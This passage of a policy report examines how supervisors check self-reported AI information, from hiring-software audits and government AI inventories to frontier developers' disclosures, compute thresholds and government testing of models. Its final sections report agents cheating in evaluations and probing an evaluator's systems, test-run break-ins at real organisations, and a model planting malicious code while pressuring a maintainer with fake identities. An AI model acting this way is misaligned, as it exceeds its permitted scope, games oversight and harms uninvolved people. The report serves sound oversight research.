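The study doesn't show how many of the employers without an audit, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion, and the employer judges whether it does. Two companies can use the same software and have different duties because one gives its score slightly more weight. An employer without an audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider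 can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

The researchers asked the employers to correct any mistakes, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits that met the study's definition. The other said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, so a missing audit can be a sign that the law is working.

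The audits that employers publish probably look better than the ones they withhold. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result can save an employer money, because the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant win more than that in court.

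Published ratios can also be wrong because applicants often don't state their race or sex. Suppose an audit covers 400 men and 400 women, and the software selects 200 of the men and 180 of the women. The published ratio is 0.9. Suppose also that another 200 applicants, half of them men, did not state their sex. If the software selected 60 of these men and 20 of these women, the true selection rates would be 52% for men and 40% for women, and the ratio would be 0.77. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

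### Government inventories

The other checks on AI reports concern public bodies, which have no competitors and rarely face fines. Their mistakes are therefore more likely than a firm's to come from ignorance or confusion.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, checked the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. The agencies had listed 1,241 use cases but gave no stage of development for 346. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the stage of at least one system as "FDA approved", which was not among the options. Agencies also included 277 research projects that the instructions excluded. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Officials blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions.

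The five agencies with complete entries had only 19 use cases between them, or 1.5% of the total. A short list is easier to fill in correctly, so these agencies may not have been more careful than the others.

GAO compared the entries with the instructions but did not search the agencies for AI missing from the lists, so its figures measure only how well agencies completed the forms. The Justice Department's inventory was one of the five without gaps, but it had only four entries. That seems few for a department that includes the FBI, even though agencies could leave out classified systems.

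Checks of individual systems found a different kind of error. The Department of Homeland Security listed two AI systems for cybersecurity, but one was not AI. GAO found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the department had not verified whether its entries were described correctly. Such errors make trends hard to interpret. GAO reported in 2025 that use cases at 11 agencies had risen from 571 to 1,110 in a year, but nobody knows how much of the increase came from better counting.

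In the Netherlands, 70 government organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they were using or had used 433 AI systems. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that only 5% of these, about 22 systems, were in the government's public Algorithm Register. Anyone who used the register to learn how much AI the government had would have missed nearly all of it. Leaving out the other 95% didn't necessarily break a rule, because not every system has to be in the register, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes. Both the court's count and the register also rely on what organisations report about themselves. The cabinet conceded in August 2025 that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

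The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) found that the organisations it examined had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems, and it saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk. In a presentation of the findings, it quoted one organisation that had provisionally labelled its simpler systems "minimal" risk and expected to "reclassify some systems" once it had assessed them properly.

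Two years earlier, the Netherlands Court of Audit had examined nine government algorithms directly and found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). With so small a sample, the share of all government algorithms that failed could plausibly have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, even if the court had chosen the nine at random. But an inventory would probably not have revealed the six failures.

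### Fraud that nobody finds

A back-check measures what one source missed, but it is much harder to count what every source missed. The best attempt comes from research on corporate fraud and relies on the collapse of an accounting firm.

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies until the scandal over its client Enron destroyed it. From late 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors examined its former clients far more closely than other companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared how much existing fraud came to light in the two groups. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, d the probability that a fraud comes to light in normal times, and D the probability under this extra scrutiny. Fraud then emerges at a share df of ordinary companies and Df of Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first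 by the second gives

df / Df = d / D.

If Andersen's former clients committed fraud as often as ordinary companies, the share of frauds that normally come to light can't be more than the rate of fraud found at ordinary companies divided by the rate found at the former clients. It would equal that ratio only if every fraud at the former clients was found. If fraud emerged at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, for example, at most a third of frauds would normally come to light.

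The best estimate of the share of frauds that are detected is about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. At least two-thirds would therefore stay hidden, despite the auditors, regulators, reporters and employees who might have exposed them. The result depends on the definition of fraud, and for one measure, based on SEC enforcement, the share detected was 52%.

The calculation assumes that f was the same in both groups. If Andersen had been a lax auditor, its clients might have committed more fraud to begin with, and the estimate of d would be too low. Earlier studies found Andersen's audits no worse than its competitors', which supports this assumption. The cases are also only allegations, mostly settled out of court, and lawyers may have been more willing to bring weak ones against companies already under suspicion.

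The one-third figure should not be applied to AI. Fraudsters hide what they do, whereas many AI failures are accidents that nobody is hiding. But few outsiders have as much access or motive to look for AI failures as investors have to look for fraud. The method behind the figure would transfer better. For example, when Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, a supervisor could have ordered all clients of the outside testing company involved to search their old test runs, then compared the results with what other developers had reported without such a search.

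### Estimating what two sources miss

Supervisors don't have to wait for a scandal. The calculation that examiners can use to check a bank's AI inventory also works for incidents. Suppose that firms report 40 incidents in a year, that examiners find 30, and that 12 are on both lists. The firms therefore reported 12 of the examiners' 30, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of

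40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 escaped both.

The method assumes that an incident's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. Deliberate concealment breaks this assumption. If the firms also had 50 incidents that they left out of their reports and hid from examiners by deleting the logs, the true total would be 150, but neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 100. The estimate covers only incidents that had some chance of appearing on each list. Incidents that both firms and examiners find hard to notice also make it too low, as do a bank's unregistered systems.

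The estimate can also be too high. If examiners concentrate on firms that have reported nothing, fewer of the incidents they find will already be on the firms' list. With an overlap of six instead of 12, the estimate would be 200. The estimate also rises if a firm and an examiner describe the same incident so differently that nobody matches the two reports, so reports need dates, system names and log numbers.

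Chance also affects estimates based on numbers this small. An overlap of nine would have given an estimate of 133, and an overlap of 15 would have given 80. A supervisor should publish such an estimate as a range and, if it suspects concealment, treat the estimate as a minimum.

### What makes reports more accurate

Random back-checks have the best evidence behind them, and they can be used to correct survey results as well as deter false answers. Suppose 500 lenders answer a survey about generative AI, and 200 say they use it in credit decisions. The supervisor picks 60 of the other 300 at random, asks for their network logs and interviews a few loan officers. If 12 of the 60 turn out to use it, about 20% of the "No" answers were wrong, and the true number of users is nearer 260 than 200. The supervisor can correct its published figure without checking the other 240. It also has an estimate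 of the self-reporting bias, which no survey of AI use in finance has yet measured this way. The correction works whether the 12 lenders were ignorant, confused or lying.

Gujarat's results also support taking the choice of auditor away from the firm. A supervisor could keep a list of qualified AI auditors, assign them itself, and pay them a fixed fee from a levy on the firms. This matters for Illinois, where large developers will need independent audits from 2028. Assigning a new auditor at random every year could waste the months an auditor spends learning how a complicated model works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is costly for an auditor to get to know a client. If only three organisations were competent to audit a frontier developer, drawing one at random would achieve little, but the developer still could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome result.

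Paying auditors more would probably not work alone. An auditor who expects no back-check can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

Penalties for false answers likewise do little unless someone checks the answers. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors, and New York City could already fine employers, but neither threat had much effect while hardly anybody checked. Penalties also need to be small enough for the supervisor to use. Losing the accuracy bonus in Gujarat cost a careless auditor up to a third of the top fee and required no hearing, whereas a regulator may hesitate for years before ending someone's business. A reasonable equivalent for firms would be a modest automatic fine for each answer that a back-check disproves, with no fine if the firm corrects the answer before the check. The fine should also apply when a firm didn't know its answer was false but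 could easily have found out, because otherwise firms will have a reason not to look.

Supervisors can learn more from their sources by using one to decide what to check in another. The students in New York could not tell which employers used hiring software, but the software's vendors know who their customers are. If the city obtained customer lists from the vendors, it could ask each customer without a published audit to explain why the law did not apply. The inspectors did much the same when they checked hospitals' incident reports against patients' medical records.

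If examiners follow leads, however, the calculation becomes unreliable, because their findings are no longer a random sample or independent of the other lists. A supervisor could spend most of its examiners' time on leads and reserve a fifth, the share that Gujarat back-checked, for firms chosen at random.

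## What frontier developers tell supervisors about their models

Even an error-free survey of banks would not show a supervisor whether a new AI model can break into their payment systems, because the banks don't know. Only the developer is likely to have tested this.

### Why counting AI use misses capability

Developers may not know that a model has a dangerous ability until they have tried hard to draw it out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

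The result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of system in 2% of attempts. A developer that makes 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes, while one that makes 200 has less than a 2% chance. The less thorough developer could truthfully write "We tested for this and found nothing", even though an attacker may make thousands of attempts. If a supervisor's questionnaire covered only the result, that developer would benefit from having stopped early.

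In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluator METR that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. They studied only public models.

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they have released. In December 2026, Anthropic published a chart of its models' capabilities that included three unreleased ones, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A survey of deployers would have missed all three because no deployer had them.

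Answers about capability also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers. Two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, had scored 54.8% and 50.3%. The report covered events only up to 15 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. By the end of November, Anthropic had at least two models newer than anything in the report. Britain's survey of AI in finance, held every two years, could miss several generations of models.

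### What bank supervisors could see of Claude Mythos

In 2026, financial supervisors had to respond to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Australia's APRA warned that such frontier models would probably make cyberattacks more likely, faster and larger. It told banks, insurers and pension trustees to find and fix their own flaws much sooner, but proposed no new requirements.

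APRA could give these instructions only to the firms that might be attacked. It can ask a bank how long software repairs take, but it does not supervise Anthropic, and no bank could have told APRA how many flaws Mythos would find. APRA also noted that AI often comes inside larger software packages, which makes it hard for firms to see how vendors train, update or restrict the models. Some banks may therefore not know which model they are running.

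New York's financial regulator and Britain's FCA also worked through the firms they supervise. Bank supervisors are right to get those firms to prepare, since a bank has to defend itself whoever built the model. But a bank supervisor will usually learn about a new model when the developer announces it, unless a supervisor of developers passes on a warning. If thieves stole the weights of an unreleased model, banks might face attacks that use a model their supervisor had never heard of.

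### The Commerce Department's proposal

The US Commerce Department ran the nearest thing to a supervisory survey of frontier developers. An October 2023 executive order directed it to make developers of powerful models report to the government. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024).

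Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The same would have applied to anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which could in theory complete such a run in about 12 days. The Bureau would then have sent the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fill in any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

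The questions had to cover the company's training plans, how it protected the training process and the model's weights, and who owned and held those weights. They also had to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The Bureau wanted to know whether models could help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy themselves.

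This was a much better way to learn about capability than the surveys of banks, because it was compulsory, it covered models before their training began, and the Bureau could follow up. The statute behind it, the Defense Production Act, also authorises the government to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, so officials could have checked the answers.

Its main weakness was that it asked for test results without requiring any tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon could have truthfully answered that it had no results to report. The listed topics also left out how hard the testers had tried, although the Bureau could have added a question about that.

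The public would have learned little, because the statute generally forbids the government from publishing such answers. The same protection covered the compulsory January 2024 survey, so outsiders can't judge how informative the companies' replies were.

President Trump repealed the executive order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes the repeal in discussing export controls that used a similar computing threshold. But California adopted the 10^26 figure in state law later that year.

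### What developers must disclose now

California's SB 53 makes some of this information public. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessment and describes any role outside evaluators played. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a basic report on each model.

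Developers have a lot of freedom over what these documents contain. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law does not prescribe "any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. This can make the disclosures hard to compare. One developer may state how many attempts its testers made, while another may write only that "experts tested the model extensively". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that one of the choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

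Developers may also redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. An attorney general investigating a developer can therefore look for the missing passages, but readers of the public version have to trust the developer's description.

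| | What anyone can read | What only the supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|
| California | Frameworks; transparency reports on released models | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use; incident reports |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frameworks; transparency reports on released models | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use; incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full frameworks and model reports; answers to the Commission's requests |

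The American public therefore has no right to a report on a model that its developer has not released. The state receives only a summary, usually every three months. If Anthropic had reported at the end of September 2026, its November model could have been in use for weeks before the next summary was due. California must also publish anonymous, aggregated information about incidents each year from January 2027, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. With so few large developers, the state may have to keep these totals vague to avoid identifying anyone.

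AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should reveal more because auditors, unlike ordinary readers, can ask for the test records behind a framework and check whether the developer did what it promised.

A yearly audit would still miss a lot. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic and other large developers disagree about the proposal. Assessments every four months would keep up with new models better than yearly ones, but if developers choose and pay the evaluators, they create the same conflict of interest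 that spoiled Gujarat's pollution audits.

In Europe, a developer that has signed the code of practice must send the AI Office a full model report around the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the Act's computing threshold. The Commission should therefore hear about some models while they are still in training. However, a developer that plans to use a model only internally could argue that the duty does not apply.

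Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, and it can fine a provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This works well when the Commission knows what to look for, but it is harder to request the result of a hacking test that nobody outside the company knows about. The Commission should therefore start by asking for a list of all tests for dangerous capabilities, including unfinished ones. It can also carry out its own evaluation of a model under Article 92.

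### Which models the thresholds cover

Most of these duties depend on how much computing went into a model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. A model below that threshold is not a "frontier model" under California's law, however capable it is.

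The rules count computation differently.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal | More than 10^26 | A single training run |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | All computing used to improve the model before release, including making synthetic training data |

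Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's original training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. California would add the two and cover the model because of its 1.2 × 10^26 total. The Commerce Department would have missed the model if it had counted the two stages as separate runs.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure already includes these later stages, so the wider count doesn't bring in the Claude models. Vladimir Nesov notes in the same thread that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If any of them did, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and must publish and follow a framework. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so the company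 could lawfully release its other models without one. A competitor that kept every model below the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, even if its models were just as capable.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would meet the EU's definition but not California's. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities. This allows it to cover capable models that were trained efficiently, as long as it finds out about them.

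Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, creates another gap. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 4 × 10^25. California counts the operations used to change "a preceding foundation model", but the small model is arguably new, so its count would probably be 4 × 10^25. The EU would add the operations used to generate the training data, though perhaps not those used to train the large model.

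As training becomes more efficient each year, developers can also build more capable models without reaching a fixed compute threshold. Nesov guesses that an early version of Fable may have needed about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods are roughly three times as efficient. If he is right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, the threshold itself. Even if his figures are wrong, efficiency will keep improving.

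Outsiders can't easily check which models SB 53 covers. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said people often overestimate how much computing Anthropic's models need. An official who relied on public estimates would have concluded that the law covered models it did not.

California can fix this in the first yearly review of its definitions, due by 1 January 2027. The review has to aim for outside verification and for simple definitions that a developer can apply before training starts, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In November 2026 the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

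The simplest change would be to lower the threshold to 10^25, the figure in a federal bill that Anthropic reportedly drafted. The investor David Sacks objects that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, since training at that scale will get cheaper. California's revenue test would exempt most start-ups from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a company that had raised billions of dollars from investors and had no product to sell yet.

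Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on it. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A supervisor that relied on loss alone could therefore miss much of a model's skill at hacking.

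It would be better to base coverage on how much a developer spends on computing for AI development in a year. Any company above a set amount would report on its most capable models, however little computing each had taken. Supervisors could check the spending against cloud invoices and chip purchases, and a company could not avoid reporting by training a model efficiently.

### How complete the disclosures are

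The broadest measure of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics started in 2023. For the first edition, they compiled public information on ten companies, scored it against 100 indicators and let the companies dispute the results. In 2024, 14 companies submitted their own reports.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to about 40. New indicators may explain some of the fall, so companies did not necessarily withdraw information they had once shared. They were least open about a few subjects, including training computation, which is a problem for laws that use it to decide who must report.

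The index is less useful for judging the risks of frontier capabilities. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, but IBM does not build the most advanced models, so its lead is little help in judging dangerous capabilities. The index also focuses on companies' flagship models, which leaves out unreleased ones, and it gives credit for disclosing a fact without testing whether it is true.

Checking whether a developer's conclusions follow from its evidence requires access to the company, which METR has had at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests of research skill and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

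In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

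That seems a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a supervisor. Withholding it also means that readers may be unable to check the conclusion of a published report, even an honest one. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Every supervisor should require the same disclosures in published reports, so that readers know when the main evidence is missing and don't mistake what remains for the whole case.

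Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it meant. A disaster agency without specialists could do very little with the same evidence.

### What a useful survey would ask

In a compulsory survey of frontier developers, as in a survey of banks, supervisors should ask for facts they can check later. They should also accept "we have not tested this" as an answer, or developers will describe a weak test as a thorough one.

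| Question | Record that could confirm the answer |
|---|---|
| What is the most capable model in internal use, when did staff start using it, and what can it access? | Server logs and access permissions |
| How much computing went into each of the strongest models, counting every stage and any larger model it learned from? | Records from the computing clusters |
| For each dangerous ability, how many attempts did testers make, with what tools and computing budget, and with which safeguards switched off? | Logs of test runs |
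| Which results has the developer kept out of its published reports, and why? | The full list of tests, compared with the reports |
| Which planned tests has it postponed or cancelled? | Test plans and staff messages |

The question about cancelled tests addresses developers that cancel a test to avoid learning something they would have to disclose. A developer can have a good reason to cancel a test, but it would have to state its reason, and a false reason would be easier to penalise than silence.

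Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures: how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a developer divides up its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Supervisors could make these measures compulsory, but would have to define them. If one developer counts code that an AI suggested and another counts only code that an AI wrote without help, their totals won't be comparable.

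The survey should be quarterly, with an update within two weeks whenever a developer begins using a substantially stronger model. With only a quarterly survey, the supervisor might not have heard of Anthropic's November model until January. "Substantially stronger" needs a definition, such as a set improvement on an agreed group of tests. The supervisor would have to change the tests as models came to solve them.

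A thematic review could then compare how every large developer tests for one dangerous ability, such as hacking. The supervisor would request the test plans, the raw results, any criticism from colleagues and the memo in which managers decided to use or release the model. If one developer made 2,000 attempts at a task and another made 20, the supervisor could ask the second why it thought 20 were enough, which the supervisor would have little reason to ask after reading only one developer's report.

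With so few developers, the supervisor could review all of them and avoid the selection problems of ASIC's review of Australian firms. But it could not hide their identities in the published version as easily as ASIC did, so it might have to publish only the methods that worked best and the range of effort it found.

### Burden and leakage

The burden on developers looks manageable. The Commerce Department estimated that its reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time. A survey that took ten times as long would still occupy only about two full-time employees per company. The greater problem is that some answers would have to come from the few people who run the tests, leaving them less time for testing. California, New York,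 Illinois and the EU could reduce that problem by accepting the same form.

The risk of leaks is a stronger objection. A file that shows which dangerous abilities a model has, and how testers drew them out, would be useful to competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services. If four supervisors each held every developer's file, a thief would need to break into only the least secure supervisor to get them all.

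Officials can also change jobs. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. These moves were not improper, and supervisors need people with this expertise. But an official who has read one developer's secrets should not be free to join its competitor a month later, so supervisors would need waiting periods, and would have to pay enough to attract specialists despite them.

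A supervisor can avoid most of the risk of leaks by not collecting the most dangerous material. The survey would ask for dates, counts, scores and the names of tests. Working attacks, biological details and training methods would stay on the developer's computers, where examiners could read them. Examiners would then depend more on the developer's cooperation, and the developer could alter a file before they arrived. To guard against this, the developer could send the supervisor a digital fingerprint of each file when it completes the survey. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

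Even a list of test names and scores could help a competitor slightly, for example by revealing that a line of research works. That risk seems worth accepting, because without the list a supervisor could only test models that developers had chosen to announce.

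## Testing frontier models directly

A supervisor with a full list of a developer's models and tests still has only the developer's account of what happened in those tests. To check that account, someone else has to run the models. The CFPB's examiners did something similar when they built alternatives to lenders' credit models, but they were looking for harm already recorded in the lenders' files. Examiners of a frontier model mostly look for harm that has not happened yet, so they have to set the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and see how far it gets. They also need to test the safeguards, read the developer's logs and find out how its own staff use the model.

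### What each level of access allows

| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | Use the model as a customer would | What customers can get it to do, and how well its safeguards resist misuse |
| Version without safeguards | Set dangerous tasks that the public version would refuse | The least that the model can do, and so the least that a thief with its weights could do |
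| Records of tests and internal use | Search transcripts that the developer already holds | How often certain failures occurred, and whether the developer's reports match its records |
| Weights, code and internal systems | Confirm which model is running, train it further and study its inner workings | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether more training brings out more ability |
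| Staff and workplace | Interview engineers and watch AI agents at work | Whether the developer follows its own safety rules, and what its agents have permission to do |

A tester with only the public version of a model can't tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has one that its safeguards block. At the end of 2025, the UK government reported that its testers needed several hours to find a general way round a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. But they still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. A supervisor should therefore want to know what a model can do without its safeguards, as well as how strong those safeguards are.

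Testers also need transcripts because scores can mislead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that models sometimes cheat in its evaluations. In one hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitoring may miss some cases.

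Sometimes a request for records is enough to expose a problem. In July, Anthropic searched its test runs and found three break-ins at real organisations. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside organisation, METR, to read, the company found a set of runs that its search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

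### Compulsory access in Europe

The European Commission can force a provider to let it test a model. Under *Article 92* of the current text of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

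The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) gives testers access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, with at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. The provider must also remove any technical constraint that would materially impede the evaluation, which probably includes safeguards that make the model refuse a test. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do. That makes sense, because a developer that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them.

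On paper, this covers most of the levels in the table. The rules contain less about staff, although the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. The dialogue should help testers choose what to examine, but it also gives the provider notice, so the AI Office should order the provider to preserve its logs before the dialogue starts.

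Article 92 provides for separate evaluations, each with a stated purpose and deadline, but not for a permanent presence. It may also not cover models that a developer uses only internally, because the Act exempts research and testing before release. However, the July regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law. That power would be much less useful if the Commission could never examine a model before its release, but a court may have to decide whether it can.

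### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

AISI has far more experience of testing than the Commission but no power to compel a developer, so this report treats it as a testing body and not a supervisor. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop good practice with the industry, some of which might later become formal standards.

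The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which seems to have become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

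An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second American scheme, which tests models for hacking ability. National security agencies set a classified benchmark, and developers whose models reach it may give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners". The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

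The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for these models and decides which ones meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can then catch a mistake. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could learn from a published benchmark which abilities matter most. But the government could let a second group of people with security clearances check the results without publishing anything.

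The larger weakness is that a 30-day testing window before release comes too late for a model the developer has already used internally for months, and misses any model it never releases. A voluntary scheme also lets the developer decide which models and versions to submit, and whether to keep cooperating after a bad result.

### What a British test found

AISI's evaluation in July 2026 shows what a government can learn by agreement. AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network, and ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

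On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and had used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed them all. Its *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the task.

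| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. Anthropic disclosed its own three break-ins two days after the alert, but those happened in different tests. The public learned about the fake identities because a government body had run the model itself and read the transcripts.

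The test also had flaws, which AISI disclosed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the challenge. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, either. These errors may have made the misconduct more common, but they don't fully explain it, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

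The results are weak evidence of how often customers will see such behaviour, since customers can't use the model in this configuration. They are better evidence about internal use, because a developer's own staff may also give agents internet access, difficult goals and fewer safeguards.

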